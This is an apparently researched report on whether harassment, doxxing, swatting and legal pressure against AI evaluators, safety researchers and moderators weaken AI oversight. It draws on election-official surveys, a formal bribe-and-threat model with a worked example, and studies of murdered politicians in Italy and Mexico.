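# Targeted harassment of AI safety researchers, moderators and evaluators, and its effect on oversight

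## Who oversees AI, and what their work depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies employ people to look for dangers in their own systems. Others do this from outside, at testing organisations, government institutes and universities, and on the platforms where AI-made text and images circulate. All of them hold oversight roles, which are jobs that involve checking the conduct or products of others and give the holder the ability to report, restrict or block them. People in similar jobs in older fields, such as elections, public health and disinformation research, have faced targeted harassment. This consists of threats, abuse, exposure or legal pressure that singles out identifiable people because of their work and goes beyond criticism of it. Harassment plainly harms the people targeted, but it is less clear whether it also makes their institutions worse at oversight, and whether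 the oversight of AI could suffer in the same way.

The number of people in these jobs is about to grow. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed with the White House to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

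### The roles

Safety researchers inside AI companies test their employer's models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, and design safeguards. Their managers decide what to do about the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a procedure in which crossing a capability threshold triggers extra safeguards, and the developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this creates a conflict of interest, because the firm that judges the risk also wants to release on schedule, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early.

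Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims. They send their findings to the developer and usually publish part of them, but the developer decides what to do. Some now work on the company's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first "embedded assessors". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.

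Staff of government AI institutes test models for the state. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, and systems that act autonomously. Brundage and colleagues note that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems before release that developers then fixed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) lists ten members, whose roles differ widely. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model.

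Most of these institutes depend on the developer's cooperation, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power to obtain access to models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation, welcomed draft rules that extend this power to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the infrastructure that hosts them and every level of access that a provider's own employees have.

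Independent red-teamers attack a system to find its flaws, often with no contract and no more access than any customer. They publish the flaws or report them to the developer, which can repair them. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research on the risk that developers will close the accounts of people who probe their models or threaten them with legal action.

Content moderators look at posts, images and videos that users or software have flagged, and decide whether they break a platform's rules. Platforms employ trust and safety staff to write and enforce those rules. AI companies employ them too, to decide what a chatbot may produce and which accounts to close. Platforms act on both groups' decisions immediately, by removing a post or suspending a user. An evaluator's report, by contrast, mostly goes to a company, which may or may not act on it.

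### Oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is an institution's ability to find problems, judge them candidly and get others to act on its findings. Its five parts are skilled people, access, candour, money and authority, which here means that someone with the power to act listens. Adan and colleagues use a similar but narrower idea, in which an evaluation is independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence, have the technical means to run and repeat the tests, and belong to an institution that lasts long enough to keep testing. They require all three conditions because an evaluator who is free to publish may still rely on precarious infrastructure, and one with ample resources may not be free to report.

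People with the skills to oversee AI are scarce. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), companies and safety officials say that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that staff move between the companies and the organisations that check them. Brundage and colleagues say that governments have trouble hiring and keeping the experts they need. In a field this small, a few departures could leave nobody competent to run a whole type of test.

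Access determines what those people can see. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers but could not inspect its workings or its training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the policy research centre GovAI, argues that risk depends on how developers use and govern models internally, which no test through an external interface can reveal.

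The proposed remedy is to embed assessors within AI developers, though the developer still controls their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week placement in which OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for further access, while Transluce may report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees.

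Candour, the willingness to state what the evidence warrants, can fail both inside and outside AI companies. OpenAI (2026) has published a policy that protects employees who raise concerns, including concerns about AI safety, but this does not show whether staff trust it. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to firms to publish their whistleblowing rules, draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust the internal channels. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using them. The appeal comes from campaigners and the excerpts are anecdotal, so they show that the fear exists but not how common it is. Outside evaluators face a related difficulty. NPR reported that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive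 conversation.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full text.

Money for independent testing comes largely from philanthropy, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes as unpredictable and insufficient. The plan proposes a common fund that the leading AI companies would pay into. Evaluators are wary of direct payment from the firms they test. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and Transluce accepts none from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies computing power and desks.

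Of the things oversight depends on, authority has the most discouraging record. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that appeared between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 described a significant risk in an identifiable model or developer. For 154 of the 179, the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a slightly wider set of 211, and binding action followed in only one case. Companies may well fix some faults without announcing it, so the count probably overstates their inaction, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether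 a warning had any effect.

These weaknesses can all be explained without harassment. For example, a company can narrow an evaluator's access, or a funder can let a grant lapse. Anyone claiming that harassment reduces oversight capacity therefore has to separate its effect from these other causes, which already keep capacity low.

### Four forms and effects of pressure

Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can reach them. The person who publishes the details need not threaten anyone, since strangers may do so. Swatting is making a false emergency report that sends armed police to someone's home. The caller typically invents a shooting or hostage-taking, and the danger comes from officers who believe the call.

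A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) can achieve its purpose even if the plaintiff loses in court, because by then the defendant has paid lawyers and spent months preparing evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies for protection against retaliatory litigation and for funding that continues even when an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions.

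A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful work or speech because they fear the consequences, whether or not anyone has targeted them personally. A single threat or lawsuit can therefore deter many people besides its recipient. The effect is hard to measure because studies that nobody starts don't appear in the published record.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that harassment could weaken the oversight of AI rests on four premises:

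1. Hostile people or organisations target holders of oversight roles because of their work.
2. Targeting changes what those people or their employers do.
3. Those changes reduce oversight capacity.
4. AI oversight roles share the features that made other roles vulnerable.

Each step in this argument can fail even if the others hold. A health officer may receive threats and carry on as before. An election official may resign and be replaced by someone who does the job equally well, so the office keeps its capacity. Even if harassment does weaken election offices, that may be weak evidence about an AI testing organisation if the two differ in whatever made the election offices vulnerable.

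The fourth premise is needed only because direct evidence about AI is lacking. As of early December 2026, no survey of harassment among AI evaluators appears to have been published. The closest work covers other subjects. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research on human participants and the obstacles to it. In October, Lorenz began collecting confidential reports of sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination within the field (*Discrimination in AI safety*, 2026). These are serious problems, but the people responsible are colleagues and employers, who are not trying to stop an inspection.

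A more relevant source is CITR (2026), a coalition of independent technology researchers, which describes smear campaigns, doxxing, institutional pressure and legal intimidation against researchers, journalists and activists who work on extremism, disinformation and online hate. This is testimony from an affected group, with no count of how many people experienced each of these. *Under Pressure* (2026) surveys the effect of legal and criminal threats on security researchers and journalists, who work in neighbouring professions.

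The evidence therefore has to come from other fields. All of them bear on whether targeting happens, but each also suits a different part of the argument. Election officials are the best case for testing whether threats make people leave, since their posts are public and vacancies are easy to see. Public health helps test whether losing staff reduces capacity, although some American state legislatures cut health officers' legal powers during the COVID-19 pandemic, so authority could shrink even where staff stayed. The cases of disinformation researchers help show how employers and funders respond, since an institution may end or narrow the work when defending it becomes too great a burden. This response is called institutional withdrawal here. The cases of security researchers and scientists bear on candour, particularly whether people under threat publish less or soften their judgement.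 Content moderation allows a comparison between managers whose names are public and workers whose names are not.

Whether AI roles resemble these others depends partly on how opponents see them. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a report by an American advocacy group that opposes what it calls the censorship industry, likens AI evaluators to the trust and safety field. It cites people who moved from disinformation research to AI safety, and it attacks METR over its chief executive's political views and its work with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with large government funding. This is weak evidence that the jobs are alike, but much better evidence that some critics of the older field already regard AI evaluators as its successors. Curi likewise found that critics had singled out evaluators for their ties to the companies and to effective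 altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Such criticism is not harassment, and questions about evaluators' conflicts of interest are fair. It does, however, put particular people in public view as participants in a political dispute, as disinformation researchers were. The roles differ more in their legal position. An election official holds an office that the law requires someone to fill, whereas an embedded evaluator works by agreement with the company under evaluation.

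## Where criticism, investigation and protest end and harassment begins

People use the word harassment for anything from a death threat to an awkward question, so any count of it depends on the definition behind it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, surveys local election officials in the United States and publishes the definitions it gives them. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), pop-up messages explained three terms to the 834 officials who took part:

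- Harassed: "persistent, uninvited behavior, attention, or actions that cause distress, fear, or discomfort", with stalking as the example.
- Abused: words, gestures or conduct that demean or offend, and that "upset, belittle, and/or humiliate" the recipient.
- Threatened: open or implied statements of "an intention to harm, injure, or cause damage" to a person or to people close to them, which suggest that someone's safety is at imminent risk.

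Under this definition, harassment must be persistent, so a single message does not qualify, however vile. Beyond that, it depends on how the recipient feels, regardless of the sender's purpose or legal right to act. Read literally, the definition covers a voter whose tenth lawful records request makes a clerk uncomfortable. Abuse needs no repetition, so one rude email is enough, but a courteous campaign to get someone sacked would not count. The definition of a threat is the narrowest. It covers hints as well as open statements, and threats against an official's family, but on a natural reading it excludes threats to sue, prosecute or dismiss someone, because they imply no imminent danger.

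Doxxing and swatting don't fit the survey's wording well. Someone who posts an official's address once, without comment, has not persisted, insulted anyone or expressed an intention to harm, and a swatting call goes to the police, not to the official. Respondents may well have reported such incidents anyway, but they would have had to read the wording loosely. The wording also largely leaves out legal pressure. The Brennan Center covered that elsewhere in the survey as a worry, and found that 45 percent of officials were concerned about politically motivated investigations.

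### What a pooled total hides

The definitions in Brennan Center (2025) are the same as those used in 2026, so a change of wording cannot explain differences between the two years. The problem is that the headline figure combines threats, harassment and abuse. In 2026, 32 percent of officials reported at least one of these, but according to the Brennan Center only 14 percent reported a threat.

The 2024 results can be broken down further because Brennan Center (2024) asked about threats separately from harassment and abuse. Thirty-four percent of officials had experienced harassment or abuse, 14 percent had received a threat, and 36 percent had experienced at least one of these. So 12 percent had experienced both, 2 percent only a threat, and 22 percent only harassment or abuse. About three in five of the 36 percent had therefore never received a threat. In that total, an official who once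 opened an insulting email counts the same as one who received a death threat. The questions also covered incidents at any time in the past, so one from years ago counts as much as one from last week.

Survey results also depend on who responds. In 2026 the Brennan Center invited 8,760 officials to take a survey, and fewer than one in ten replied. The researchers weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, but that does not correct the results if officials with something to report were more likely to respond.

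*When scientists are targeted, what helps?* (Henschel, 2025) describes a Berlin workshop where Atte Oksanen of Tampere University cited a representative study in which 30 percent of researchers had experienced some form of harassment. Clemens Blümel of the German Centre for Higher Education Research and Science Studies presented a representative German study that sorted attacks by type, from abuse on social media to threats of violence, and found that severe ones were rare. Both findings can be true, but a reader who saw only the first would probably overestimate the danger.

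### Four questions

Participants at the Berlin workshop listed how to tell criticism from harassment among the open research questions. The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop had tried to answer it in the journal *Nature* in 2016. In a passage reproduced in The Living Library's *Don't let transparency damage science*, they warned that hostile people can use shared data, post-publication peer review and social media engagement against scientists. They proposed a list of "red flags", which, according to The Publication Plan's *Harassment* (2016), concern the expertise, conflicts of interest, transparency and track record of both the researcher and the critic. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation* calls this approach "triage" and bases it on the principle that if scientists must disclose their funding and data, so must their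 critics.

*Will transparency damage science* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, found the list mostly reasonable, but objected to a flag against researchers who promote work before peer review. A larger difficulty is that the flags mainly describe the people in a dispute. An unqualified critic with a grudge may be right about an error, and an eminent one may send threats. It is more useful to look at the act, and four questions help with that:

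1. Is the target a person or the work?
2. Are the means lawful?
3. Is the cost proportionate to any legitimate aim?
4. Would the pressure stop if the target changed a finding?

Criticism of someone's work can't always leave out the person, because personal facts sometimes bear on the work. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, the evaluator that investigated the incident, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Although a marriage is private, it is fair to ask about this one because knowing about it might reasonably change how a reader weighs the findings. The investigator's religion or appearance has no bearing on the findings.

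Criticism, investigation or protest becomes harassment when it uses unlawful means, such as a threat of violence or a false call to the police. Lawful means can also amount to harassment, because a lawsuit can be lawful and still serve only to exhaust the defendant. Judging these cases involves comparing the harm to the target, including lost money and time, damaged reputation and fear, with what a legitimate aim requires, and asking whether the critic could have achieved that aim with less harm.

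The most informative thing to know is whether the pressure would stop if the evaluator changed something, but this is also the easiest to misread. Honest critics stop when an evaluator corrects a mistake. Pressure that would end in return for a change the evidence does not support is a sign of coercion. Pressure that would continue regardless can also be harassment. For example, a man who threatens a researcher because he hates her religion may carry on whatever she publishes, and he is harassing her even though he is not trying to soften her judgement.

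### An article about the "AI safety blob"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Hostile commentary followed within days. On 18 September the technology investor David Sacks called the plan the new trust and safety layer, with "unfireable EA [effective altruism] minders" inside every company (Sacks 2026, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*). Three days later the Foundation for Freedom Online published an article on the "emerging AI safety blob" that made the same comparison at greater length.

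The foundation describes AI safety as a "reinforcing system". In its account, AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover the risks, and the resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators and regulators more power. The foundation adds that investors in the AI companies also support the institutions that assess them, and that the people who define the danger offer to judge it. It argues that whoever decides what "safe" and "aligned" mean will influence what the public can read, because AI systems increasingly answer questions and interpret events. It sees a repeat of the early growth of the censorship industry, with "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and the same questions about unelected power.

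Its main example of someone who connects the two fields is Aviv Ovadya, a founder of the AI & Democracy Foundation and former fellow of the German Marshall Fund. In 2021 Ovadya sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning Donald Trump or restoring his account. They included a seven-day delay before publication, limits on how often Trump could post, expert review, and "literacy friction", which might require readers to watch instructional material and answer questions before seeing a post that broke the rules. The foundation calls this political censorship. In May 2023 OpenAI named Ovadya to a committee advising on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public participation in setting rules for AI.

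The foundation describes METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator, objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and points to METR's collaboration with RAND, which receives more than half its funding from the federal government.

Parts of this are true. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it needs access to their models and uses a significant amount that they provide for free. It also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a paid contract with the European AI Office. Voters cannot remove METR's staff, which would matter a good deal if a law ever required companies to let those staff in.

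The comparison with censorship is the weakest part. METR's research has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer and, more recently, whether anyone could detect and contain actions that no human intended. Readers can learn little about that work from Ovadya's proposals for Trump's account.

People with quite different aims have also criticised METR's independence, which makes the criticism hard to dismiss as a pretext for intimidation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and would fail the independence rules that bind accountants. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, made the same complaint on behalf of those who want AI restrained.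 *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, written from the same side, argues that evaluation organisations let companies proceed until someone demonstrates a danger, when the companies should have to demonstrate safety.

The foundation's article counts as criticism under the four questions. It deals with public appointments, published proposals, funding and political opinions. The chief executive's views on borders are the most personal item and have little to do with testing models, but readers may reasonably want to know the politics of someone who could gain public power. Publishing the article was lawful. It caused the people it names some embarrassment and the trouble of replying, which is a small burden given the importance of who supervises a major technology. The foundation objects to METR having the job at all, so a milder finding about a model would not have satisfied it.

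The article would still be legitimate criticism if a reader went on to threaten someone it names, because the threat would be the reader's act. Otherwise, one violent reader could turn criticism into harassment after the fact, and nobody could safely criticise a person whom others hate. An author takes on responsibility by printing a home address, urging readers to confront someone, or supplying new personal details while knowing that readers are using them for threats. METR would still have reason to protect its staff after a hostile article, because the risk to them does not depend on whether the author did anything wrong.

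Coordination is relevant to this distinction mainly because it can multiply the burden on the target. It does not by itself turn criticism into harassment. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, one of which was criticism of METR. All nine rose sharply after an Anthropic employee's public resignation on 8 September. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, though some prominent critics had no known connection to the industry. He searched for accounts promoting these arguments, so his sample does not measure how much of the wider criticism was organised.

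### Protests, demands for documents and hostile profiles

Suppose that demonstrators stand outside an evaluator's office every Friday with placards telling it to withdraw a report. This is ordinary protest, because it is lawful, it targets the institution, and staff can walk past and carry on working. It still meets the Brennan Center's definition of harassment, since it is persistent and uninvited and may cause discomfort. The demonstrators would also go home if the evaluator withdrew the report. If they moved to an employee's house, they would burden a family without making their argument any stronger than it was at the office.

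Legislators' demands for documents carry the force of law, and there are good reasons to make them. Legislators may want to know who paid for an evaluation, which methods the evaluator used or what it left out. Their scrutiny can also be mild. METR, for example, lists written testimony on the Hugging Face incident that its president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate on 30 September 2026. Very broad demands are more difficult. A request for the contracts and test records behind one report is proportionate, but a request for every message junior staff have sent in five years, due within a fortnight, could stop a small organisation's work and expose people who had no part in its decisions. If the committee's chairman hinted that the demand would lapse once the evaluator retracted its report, the demand would be intimidation by lawful means. Congressional subpoenas to disinformation researchers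 and OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups both raise this problem of scope and purpose.

The hardest case is a true but hostile profile of a junior employee, such as a newspaper article that accurately describes a 24-year-old tester's student politics, old posts and pronouns from public sources. Barrabi (2026) came close to this in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists*, which mocked METR's people for their views on borders and pronouns before turning to the organisation's roots in effective altruism. Those roots are a fair subject, but pronouns have no bearing on whether a test was sound, and a junior tester has no say in what the organisation publishes and no press office to answer for them. One such profile is still not harassment if it contains no threats, abuse or private details. It is poor scrutiny, because it does a lot of harm and serves very little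 legitimate purpose. A run of such profiles, or one that named the tester's street, would be harassment. If the tester had written the disputed finding, their competence and conflicts of interest would become fair subjects, though their pronouns still would not.

### Whether complaints of harassment shield overseers

Some critics think the whole vocabulary protects experts from accountability. Lewandowsky and Bishop wrote that many organised attacks involve demands for more data, often to find an analysis that makes an unwelcome result disappear. Curry (2016), a climate scientist, quoted this sentence and said most people would call that scepticism. The social scientists Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich (2016) also criticised the red flags in *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science*. A letter to *Nature*, *Transparency much more complex*, called Lewandowsky and Bishop's framing simplistic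 and objected that it relied on testimony from a narrow range of invited experts.

An overseer who complains of harassment gains sympathy, and attention shifts away from what the critic found. This is a serious concern with AI evaluators, who ask companies to open their records and can hardly refuse questions about their own. Defining harassment by the recipient's distress makes it easier to deflect criticism this way, because the person under scrutiny decides whether the scrutiny was acceptable.

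Defenders of researchers reply that a campaign can amount to intimidation even if each step in it is lawful. Lewandowsky and Bishop gave the example of endless requests for information. *Protecting expert advice for the public*, a policy briefing for the Royal Society of Canada, accepts that transparency and debate are essential to democracy, but warns that orchestrated attacks can make experts unwilling to share their results openly. Suppose an evaluator with thirty staff needs one working day to answer a request for records. One request would be reasonable, but forty from the same group in the month after an unwelcome report would take up forty working days. If the group offered to stop in exchange for a retraction, it would clearly be using the requests to pressure the evaluator into retracting the report.

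Both sides can be right, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever alleges intimidation by lawful means. They should be able to point to a series of acts, the harm they did, and some sign that they were meant to change a finding or drive a person out. Hurt feelings alone are not enough evidence. The evaluator should also answer the substance of the criticism, as METR did when it replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation, because a critic who behaves badly may still have found a real conflict of interest.

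Proof of a common purpose will often be missing. Forty strangers who have read the same article might each send an evaluator one request, with no plan and no ill will. None of them would have harassed the evaluator, even though the requests together would take up forty days of the evaluator's work.

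## How threats can weaken an institution: a model and its tests

The second and third premises, which lead from targeting to a loss of oversight capacity, can hold in several ways, some much easier to observe than others. Economists have a formal model of one of these, the loss of able applicants, and researchers have tested parts of the model on local government in Italy.

### Six channels

Harassment can reduce oversight capacity through six channels:

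- Departure: people leave because of what has happened to them or their colleagues.
- Deterred entry: able people do not apply for a role because of what happens to those who hold it.
- Self-censorship: people stay in their jobs but avoid certain subjects, studies or public statements.
- Softened judgement: people do report on a subject, but make the finding milder or later than the evidence warrants, to avoid reprisal.
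- Diverted time and money: staff answer records requests, prepare for court or arrange security when they would otherwise be checking something.
- Institutional withdrawal, as described earlier, by an employer, funder or legislature.

Departure and institutional withdrawal are the easiest to observe, because a resignation or a closed programme leaves a record. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) describes how the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded in June 2002 that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. Deterred entry is harder to see, because people who never apply don't appear in staff lists. It usually becomes known only when the person is already prominent, like the British politician Michael Portillo, who hesitated to run for the Conservative leadership in 2001 because he feared an anti-gay smear campaign.

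Researchers have to ask people about self-censorship to measure it. Uppsala University's *Fear silences women politicians in public debate* (2026) summarises a study by the political scientists Sandra Håkansson and Cecilia Josefsson, who analysed 43,000 survey responses from Swedish politicians between 2012 and 2022. In 2022, 38 percent of members of parliament said that fear of threats or harassment had kept them from speaking publicly on some issue. Over the whole period, the figure was 36 percent for women in parliament and 20 percent for men. Among local politicians, it was 18 percent for women and 13 percent for men. Migration was by far the most common subject they avoided. Avoiding a single statement was enough to be counted, so the survey does not measure how much fear reduced public debate. But these politicians were still in office, so a count of resignations would not have included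 them.

A softened judgement is harder still to detect, because the published finding looks like any other. In Talking Points Memo's *Threats And Harassment Push Some Public Officials To Quit*, the leader of a Southern California study says threats drove some politicians out of office, scared off some would-be candidates and led some elected officials to change their vote. This testimony doesn't show how often votes changed. Bank supervision in Argentina is an example closer to oversight. Dal Bó and colleagues quote economists who say supervisors there had so little legal protection that a troubled bank might keep operating even if supervisors thought the problem was serious.

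One channel can also hide another. An inspector who has toned down a report has less reason to resign, so an institution with low turnover may have lost more candour than one whose staff are leaving.

### A model of bribes and threats

The title *Plata o Plomo?* means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials. Dal Bó and colleagues count smear campaigns and legal harassment as punishments too, so the model can also apply in places where officials don't risk being shot.

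In the model, people first decide whether to apply for a public post or take a private job. Whoever gets the post then deals with a pressure group. Each person's ability equals the wage they could earn privately, and the public post pays a fixed wage, w. The group wants a favour that is worth π to it, such as a contract or, in an oversight role, a dropped finding. The official loses c by doing the favour, where c may stand for guilt, the trouble of keeping the deal secret or the risk of discovery. The group offers a bribe, b, for the favour and threatens a punishment, p, if the official refuses.

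An official who yields ends up with w + b − c, and one who refuses ends up with w − p. The official therefore yields if

b ≥ c − p

The group offers the smallest bribe that will work, b = c − p, so each additional unit of threat reduces the bribe by one unit.

With probability 1 − γ, an official cannot yield, perhaps because a superior or a journalist is watching, or because the official is incorruptible. The group then carries out its threat at some loss to itself, and this loss limits the threats it makes. If every official could yield, the group would never have to punish anyone.

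In the model, threats lower the ability of the officials recruited. Once the group has chosen its best threat, p*, an official who refuses gets w − p*. An official who yields gets w + (c − p*) − c, which is also w − p*. The threat therefore makes the post worth p* less, even for officials who yield and are never punished. Anyone who could earn more than w − p* in private work does not apply. The recruiter can see how able the applicants are and picks the best, but the best applicant now has ability w − p* instead of w.

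Bribes alone don't leave the institution with less able officials, though the officials may be corrupt. Without threats the group has to pay b = c, which exactly compensates the official for the cost of the favour, so the post is still worth w and attracts the same people.

### A worked example

Suppose that delivering a bribe costs the group βb²/2 and delivering a punishment costs it ρp²/2. A low ρ means that threats are cheap, for example because the courts are easy to misuse or the police rarely catch anyone. The group's expected profit is

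γ(π − βb²/2) − (1 − γ)ρp²/2

Because the costs rise with the square of the amount, each additional unit costs more than the one before, and the group does best with a mixture of bribe and threat. After substituting b = c − p, the group should raise the threat until the expected saving on bribes equals the expected extra cost of punishing. This gives γβ(c − p) = (1 − γ)ρp, and so

p* = γβc / (γβ + (1 − γ)ρ)

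Take w = 20, c = 10, γ = 0.5 and β = 1. If ρ = 1, the best threat is 5 and the bribe is also 5, so the official's ability falls from 20 to 15. The bribe and the punishment would each cost the group 12.5 to deliver, and each has a one-in-two chance of being needed, so the expected cost is 12.5. The group gets its favour only half the time, which means that it acts only if π is at least 25. If threats become four times cheaper, ability falls further and the group acts for much smaller stakes:

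| Case | Threat | Bribe | Official's ability if the group acts | Smallest π at which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Threats and bribes, ρ = 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Threats and bribes, ρ = 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

Making threats easier does the most damage where they were not used before. A group with 30 at stake already threatens the official when ρ = 1, so the fall in ρ lowers ability only from 15 to 12. A group with 20 at stake makes no threats when ρ = 1 but starts once ρ falls, which lowers ability from 20 to 12. Anything that makes intimidation easier could have this effect, including software that writes abusive messages or complaints in bulk.

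Cheaper bribes help officials who already faced a group but expose others to threats for the first time. If β falls to 0.5 while ρ stays at 1, the threat shrinks from 5 to about 3.3, because the group now prefers to pay. But the smallest stake worth acting on also falls, from 25 to about 16.7.

The share of officials who are able to yield also matters. If only a quarter can (γ = 0.25, with β and ρ both at 1), the threat falls to 2.5, ability recovers to 17.5, and the group needs at least 37.5 at stake. Making it harder for officials to give in therefore protects the quality of the institution. This comes partly at the expense of individual officials, because an active group now punishes three in four of them, up from one in two, although each punishment is milder. The model also bears on legal immunity and on how much officials should control at their own discretion.

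Dal Bó and colleagues add that a decline in the ability of officials can reinforce itself. Less able officials may enforce the law badly, which makes threats easier to carry out and keeps able people out of office. This effect should be weaker for an AI evaluator or an election office, since neither is responsible for catching the people who threaten it.

### What happened after the murder of Italian politicians

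*Strike one to educate one hundred* (Daniele, 2019) tested the prediction about ability using the most extreme punishment, murder. Between 1975 and 2011, 132 local politicians were murdered in Italy, and a parliamentary inquiry found links to organised crime in 97 of the cases. If a killing makes office less attractive, people who enter politics in that town afterwards should be less able than those who entered before.

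*Strike One to Educate One Hundred* (Daniele, 2015), the working-paper version, describes the method in detail. It covers about 1,350 municipalities in Sicily, Calabria and Campania from 1985 to 2012, with 43 murders, and measures politicians' ability by their years of schooling. Daniele compared the change in politicians' schooling in towns that had suffered a murder with the change in towns that had not. The comparison included only first-term politicians, who had not been in office at the time of the killing and so were unlikely to have had any part in the events that led to it.

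After a murder, politicians elected for the first time had 1 to 1.5 fewer years of schooling. The average was about 13 years, so schooling fell by roughly a tenth, or 40 to 50 percent of a standard deviation. The effect was somewhat larger at the first election after the killing but persisted at the next. Across all elected politicians, including those already in office, the fall was about a third as large. This fits the model, because someone who already has a political career would lose more by choosing another career than someone who has not yet started one.

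In neighbouring towns, schooling among first-time politicians fell by five to six months, though this estimate is less certain because it is significant only at the 10 percent level. It still matters to the wider argument because nobody in those towns had been killed, and people there apparently took the murder in the next town as a warning.

The fall in schooling is more likely to reflect a change in who was willing to stand than voters turning to parties with less educated candidates. Daniele found no shift in which kind of party governed after a murder, and schooling still fell after controlling for the winning party. But a criminal group that has just removed an opponent may put forward its own candidates, who could be less educated even if nobody else had been frightened off. Schooling is also an imperfect measure of ability, and the study did not examine whether the towns were run worse.

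*Organized Crime, Local Politicians, and State Capacity* (Lee 2023), a study of Mexico, comes closer to measuring that. It compares municipalities where assassins killed the mayor between 2002 and 2021 with municipalities where they tried and failed. Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Where the mayor died, tax collection fell by 29 percent, spending shifted from other services towards local construction, and the cost of retaining workers in their thirties and forties rose by 13 percent of their wages. Because both groups had suffered an attack, the comparison mostly captures the effect of losing a mayor violently and reveals little about the effect of being threatened. The study is still good evidence for the third premise, because it shows that violence against one official can leave a whole office less capable.

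Violence may also affect what the survivors say. Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2016), in *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*, analysed a very large set of political speeches and found that politicians from Sicily did less against the mafia when there had been more violence before their election. They also found that mafia killings reduced the vote for parties that the mafia had not captured. This second finding seems to conflict with Daniele's result on voters, although he looked at which parties governed individual towns. Politicians may have done less against the mafia because they were frightened, because the violence changed who was elected, or both.

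### Better pay, less corruption and more attacks

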